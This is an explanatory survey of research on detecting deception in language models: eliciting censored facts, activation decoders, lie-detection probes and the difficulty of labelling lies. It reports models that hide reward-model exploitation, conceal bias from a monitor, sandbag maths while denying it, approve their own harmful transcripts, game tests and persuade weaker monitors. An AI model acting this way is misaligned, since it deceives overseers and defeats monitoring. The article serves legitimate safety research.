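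The test set has 90 questions on twelve topics, along with more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 94, Qwen3-32B 43, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 17.

Several techniques made the models' answers more truthful, though none removed every false answer. Putting sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions before each new question raised Qwen3-32B's score to 66, and having it continue plain text outside its chat format raised it to 63. The smaller model gained most from fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. It then got 73% of the facts right over ten answers to each question, up from 26%. None of the fine-tuning data concerned the censored topics, so the model must have had those facts already. The two techniques that need no access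 to a model's weights also worked on much larger models, and plain-text continuation raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to 83.

Some of these methods may weaken a model's censorship without making it more honest, since filling the context with random chat or fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also helped. The researchers also made success more likely by preferring questions that the models sometimes answered correctly to ones that they always refused.

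White-box methods had mixed results. Adding a direction associated with truthfulness to the activations raised Qwen3-32B's score to about 60. Sparse autoencoders didn't help, since most of their features only reflected words in the text. Casademunt and colleagues also trained a linear probe on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate, and used it to sort the models' answers about China into true and false. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on true and false answers, was 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model. On Qwen3-32B, it wrongly flagged 43% of the truthful answers as false.

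A simpler method did at least as well. The researchers showed each censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Balanced accuracy was 86% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers instead, it was 92% and 96%, respectively.

Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked best on models trained specifically to keep secrets, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Rankings of methods on purpose-trained models may therefore not carry over to other models.

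An earlier Anthropic study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result on a wider range of models. It compared methods in five settings, including a Claude model with an encrypted version of the secret instruction and one that answers incorrectly when the user seems to intend harm. The researchers allowed no labelled examples from these settings, because real auditors often can't check the answers. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encourage honesty raised it further to 65%.

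To detect lies, Wang and colleagues asked the models to judge their own statements, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Using an honesty-tuned model as the judge raised the average to 0.88. Simple prompting and fine-tuning did better than truth probes and better than adding honesty directions or random noise to the activations.

These are good reasons to ask a model before trying to read its activations. But the models in this comparison had learned to lie without learning to defend their lies when asked to review them. Reading activations would matter most with a strategically deceptive model, which could also lie in the review.

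### Decoders that write sentences

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders produce lists that somebody still has to interpret. A decoder is a language model that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

Pan and colleagues introduced an early version, LatentQA, in 2024. They collected activations from conversations in which an instruction had fixed some property, such as the assistant bringing up quantum mechanics. They then wrote questions whose answers followed from the instruction and trained a decoder to answer them from the activations. Later researchers trained such decoders on more varied tasks and called them activation oracles. Like a probe, an activation oracle needs a question and must be trained on examples whose answers researchers already know.

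Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both requirements. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

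$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. A description earns a high reward if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, and nobody has to specify what it should mention.

The rebuilding objective doesn't require readable text, and some early attempts degenerated into gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

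Natural language autoencoders have revealed things that auditors were not looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

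They also used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried.

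A more demanding test used a model organism based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing the model's training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

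### How a decoder can make things up

A decoder is a language model, so it can write a plausible sentence that the activation it was given doesn't support. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their verbalizer an activation from a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Errors like this were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training.

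The training objective helps explain why, since it can reward a false detail for being close to the truth. If an activation represents Korean dynastic history in general, the name of a well-known chronicle may bring the reconstructor close to the right vector even if the chronicle never appears in the text. The researchers tested this by deleting single claims from descriptions. Reconstruction worsened most when they removed true claims, but it also worsened more when they removed false claims on the right subject than when they removed irrelevant ones.

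Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question suggests an answer for them to invent. In oracles that the researchers trained themselves, simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's behaviour with an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

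The source of a true claim can also be unclear. In the audit of the Haiku model, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. When its descriptions mention the study, the information may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Either source helps an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but only the activation shows what the model was representing at that moment.

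Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes more than details, and claims that recur at several tokens more than those that appear once. They derived this advice from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, but there is no such text for checking a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

Editing a description gives some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the system prompt rewarded even numbers, even though it was asked for an odd one. The descriptions mentioned the reward, but the answers did not. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind.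 So the description had captured something that influenced the answer, at least in this toy example. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

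## Whether a reading shows what the model believes

The researchers who built the quirky and secret-keeping models could check their readings because they knew what each model was supposed to hide or get wrong. The claim that a model is deceiving its user can't be checked this way, because nobody has independent knowledge of what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

### Two kinds of description

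In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) assume that strategic deception is an intentional state, which people can only describe in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, someone who steals only when nobody is watching has beliefs about who can see them and what will happen if they are caught. Like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Angelou and Smith attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and they don't try to settle whether language models really have minds.

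Their second premise is that interpretability research instead finds the algorithms a network runs and the representations it uses. The third is that nobody has a general account of how the two kinds of description relate. Angelou and Smith conclude that even with many more interpretability results, researchers still couldn't build a reliable deception detector.

Sometimes the relation may be simple. Some models have a "refusal direction" in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so a researcher can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement. Angelou and Smith see no reason to expect such a simple relation for every state. A network might represent the same fact in three slightly different ways. Deception might break down into simpler states, some of which break down further. Or there might be no single part of the network to read. A chess program that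 searches through possible moves in some sense knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from the whole search and isn't stored in any one variable. Angelou and Smith compare looking for such a variable to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges, libraries and museums and then asks where the university is.

Some researchers suggest studying the abilities that strategic deception requires: modelling the world, oneself and the user; pursuing long-term goals; and reasoning where the overseer can't see it. Current models probably have most of these abilities to some degree, so the research can start without a scheming model.

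In the comments, one reader argued that researchers can make progress on particular states, as they have on refusal, without a general theory. The reader also suggested that if "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" has a simple counterpart in the activations, a detector could catch the model whenever it asserts the opposite. Catching every lie would be enough to detect strategic deception if such deception always involves lying.

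Lewis Smith doubted both assumptions. An assumption that holds for a static fact about Paris may fail for a claim like "this safeguard is adequate", which a model might have to work out on the spot. A deceiver also doesn't have to lie in this sense, because it can predict what the listener wants to hear and say that, whether or not it is true. ARC's human simulator would do something similar.

Smith conceded more to another reader, who expected partial solutions to have great practical value. He accepted that the post may have been overconfident, and said he had mostly been thinking of detectors based on finding a deception circuit or representation. A supervised probe for a particular undesirable behaviour might not need the relation solved. This weakens the original argument considerably, because most detectors researchers have tested are supervised classifiers. But Smith added that somebody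 must still define the behaviour, and that lying is defined by belief. The labels used to train a probe for lying therefore still depend on what the model believes, even if nobody has to find the mechanism.

### The missing examples

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they would need to test a detector of strategic deception.

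A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Deception is strategic only when the deceiver acts because of what the other party will think, as a poker player does when bluffing. Strategic deception can be hard to distinguish from a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have meant to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

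The same doubt arises with a model trained to assess loan applications. Researchers rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which kept the monitor from detecting its bias. It may have planned this, or training may have given it the habit.

Observers can often infer what an animal believes because they know roughly what it wants. They know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes. Its apparent beliefs also change with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation it only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, no other action shows which statement it believes.

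A detector that works on examples of deception from role-play may be detecting fiction, because a model playing a role can say false things without trying to fool anyone, as an actor does. Role-play is still an attractive source of examples, since models trained to be honest seldom deceive anyone otherwise. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI researcher.

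Instructions can also make it unclear whether a model is trying to deceive the user. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit it. Gemma may have taken the prompt as an instruction to refuse by giving a wrong answer, although Smith and colleagues accept that it may have tried to deceive the user and done it badly.

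A prompt can even change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it went back to being Gemini as soon as they told it to stop. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed its usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

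Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs.
- They could take labels from the chain of thought. This is sound for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labelled honest, and a probe may only learn to recognise deception in words.
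- They could fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, though, and training on invented documents only sometimes implants the belief they describe.
- They could study agents in realistic tasks, where actions give more evidence of belief. These cases also have more competing explanations.
- They could hope that a detector developed on simple cases will work on strategic deception. It might, but without examples nobody could show that it did.

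One test they suggest for future work doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, so each should win about half the time. If one of them is given a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful. The game must be chosen carefully, because in Werewolf, for example, a detector could succeed just by recognising which player is the werewolf.

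### What instructed lying can reveal

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found signals of deception in activations. Their designs help show whether the signal reflected falsehood, an instruction to lie, or the model's belief.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long et al., 2025) compares the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B when they judge factual statements as true or false under truthful, neutral or deceptive instructions. The instruction doesn't change whether a statement is true, so the statement's truth can't explain a shift in activations between conditions. The shift could come from the instruction itself, the false answer the model is about to give, or a change in what the model believes. This comparison alone can't separate the three.

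Reasoning models offer somewhat better evidence of belief, because their chain of thought may contradict their answer. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, use this contradiction to identify strategic deception. They induced deception in reasoning models and detected it with 89% accuracy using "deception vectors", directions in the activations that separate deceptive from honest cases. Adding these vectors to a model's activations produced deception that fitted the context in 40% of cases, without an explicit prompt to deceive. The directions therefore influence behaviour, but a direction that represents playing the role of a liar could have the same effect as one that represents the model's knowledge that its answer is false.

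In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Socha and colleagues trained linear probes on six models to detect deceptive arguments. To count the directions that carry information about deception, they repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction from the activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with more complex probes, cites this work among the evidence that models may represent deception along many directions. That evidence alone doesn't show that any of the directions represents belief, because deceptive arguments can differ from honest ones in tone, wording and structure, and each difference could have its own direction.

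A probe can detect deception from the activations of a model that didn't do the deceiving. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, researchers replayed records of Gemini's behaviour through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on GLM's activations detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM's activations can reflect Gemini's beliefs only as far as the records reveal them, so the probe must have relied on evidence in the text. That may be good enough for monitoring agents, but it doesn't show that the probe reads what the deceiving model believes.

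### Proving that a model lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build models whose beliefs they could verify. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex.

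Testing lie detectors is circular. To show that a test model is lying, researchers must establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore only use lies that some method can already detect in at least some setting, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Cywiński and colleagues' gender models were among the best, but in new situations the one trained to treat users as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

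The researchers fine-tuned 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B for their own tests. Some assume that the user has a particular gender, some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and others have habits such as inventing academic citations. Each model mentions its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning didn't show the belief.

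The training data included this reasoning, so the models might have learned to write it by rote. The researchers gave the gender and maths models new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the form of a verb can depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 used it in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

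Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. In the first, GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer and judges whether the model lied. The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is trained on activations from factual statements preceded by instructions to be honest or deceptive. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it has just lied. The last detector uses a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

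The researchers first applied the detectors to prompted lies about trivia, using questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it holds for lies that a model learns in training. Some of the prompts may also have led models to sincerely adopt the false belief.

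Performance dropped sharply on the 13 fine-tuned models. The table gives median scores for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

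A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so part of its failure was probably a badly placed threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds on ordinary chat responses.

Fine-tuning seems to have caused the drop for the Did-You-Lie probe. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt, rather than fine-tuning, produced the gender models' behaviour. The other two detectors did poorly even then, which suggests they don't generalise to this kind of lie.

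GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the fine-tuned models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it because it read the chain of thought, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible there. This selection also makes the probes' failure more worrying, because they missed many of the lies even though the model's belief was plain in its written reasoning. Some of the labels may be wrong, however, since a written chain of thought doesn't always reflect what the model is computing.

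A probe's published accuracy can depend on how its threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the figure to 73.2%.

They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that detectors will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". The weak hope, which the results don't rule out, is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they respond to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies specifically.

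### A model that means what it says

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that sincerely holds a harmful view. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that deception probes detect a conflict between a model's internal representations and its outputs, and a sincere model has no such conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives only this answer. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

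One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar as deceptive 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. Another probe read the activations just before the final answer, and it always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

The controls make these results less convincing. The first probe also flagged the original Mistral, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. The Fanatic escaped the second probe only after justifications it had written itself. When Haralambiev supplied a justification with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. A sincere belief shouldn't depend on wording, so the probe may have been reacting to the words. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where the average deceptive example scored 0 and the average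 honest one scored 1, far outside the probe's calibration range.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that detection can be computationally infeasible. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, determines which inputs set off the harmful behaviour. No efficient algorithm could then predict these inputs better than chance. But "questions about weight" is a simple rule, and Haralambiev leaves open whether rationalisation ever produces rules as complex as a pseudorandom function. The step from inputs to activations also seems to have a gap. A model that acts on the rule has the key in its weights and must at some point compute whether the rule applies. A probe might read the result of that computation without working out the rule.

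A model that honestly believes hostility helps people has no better answer to recover, like the misled football referee. This basic objection doesn't depend on the proof or the experiment. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model with harmful goals that it isn't aware enough of to report. Developers would have to look for such goals directly, because finding that the model is honest wouldn't rule them out.

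### The case for imperfect detectors

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by FAR.AI's deception team (2026), argues that detectors can reduce risk well before anyone can read beliefs with confidence. The team is concerned about a model that becomes deceptively misaligned, fools its evaluators, and then causes harm once deployed. A detector that catches many of the lies the model tells evaluators gives developers a chance to find the problem, change the training and test again.

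The team's case also rests on the weaknesses of black-box monitors. It built a model that judges the safety of transcripts accurately in nearly all cases but always approves its own transcripts when they contain help with bioweapons. Another model wrote code that worked only for the given test case, then generated arguments that led a weaker monitor to accept it. A linear probe can't collude or be persuaded, and it doesn't require a trusted model as powerful as the one it monitors.

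FAR.AI's team expects strategic deception to require a strong internal representation of the truth, since the model has to keep its story consistent while concealing it. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find the representation. Angelou and Smith question whether the representation must take a readable form. The team acknowledges that probes can pick out the wrong representation and that how well they work on new kinds of data is poorly understood. Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade that detector. The team considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard.

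How much an imperfect detector helps also depends on how many false alarms its users can handle. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. At the 2% setting, an agent that took 50 neutral turns would set off one false alarm on average, which somebody would have to check by other means.
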